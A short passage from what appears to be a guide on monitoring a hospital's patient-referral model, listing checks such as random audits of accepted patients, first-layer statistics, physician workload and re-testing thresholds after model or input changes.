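- **A random sample of accepted patients.** Physicians see the referred patients, so the model's errors on accepted ones can go unnoticed. If 300 random checks find no dangerous error, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 1%.
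- **The first layer's $r$ among accepted patients.** If it rises while the final variance does not, later layers may be hiding a change in the population.
- **The physicians' workload and error rate.** Both affect the cost of a referral, and with it the right threshold.
- **Changes to the model or its inputs.** After retraining, a new laboratory method or a software update, the old threshold no longer has evidence behind it, and the hospital should set and test it again.
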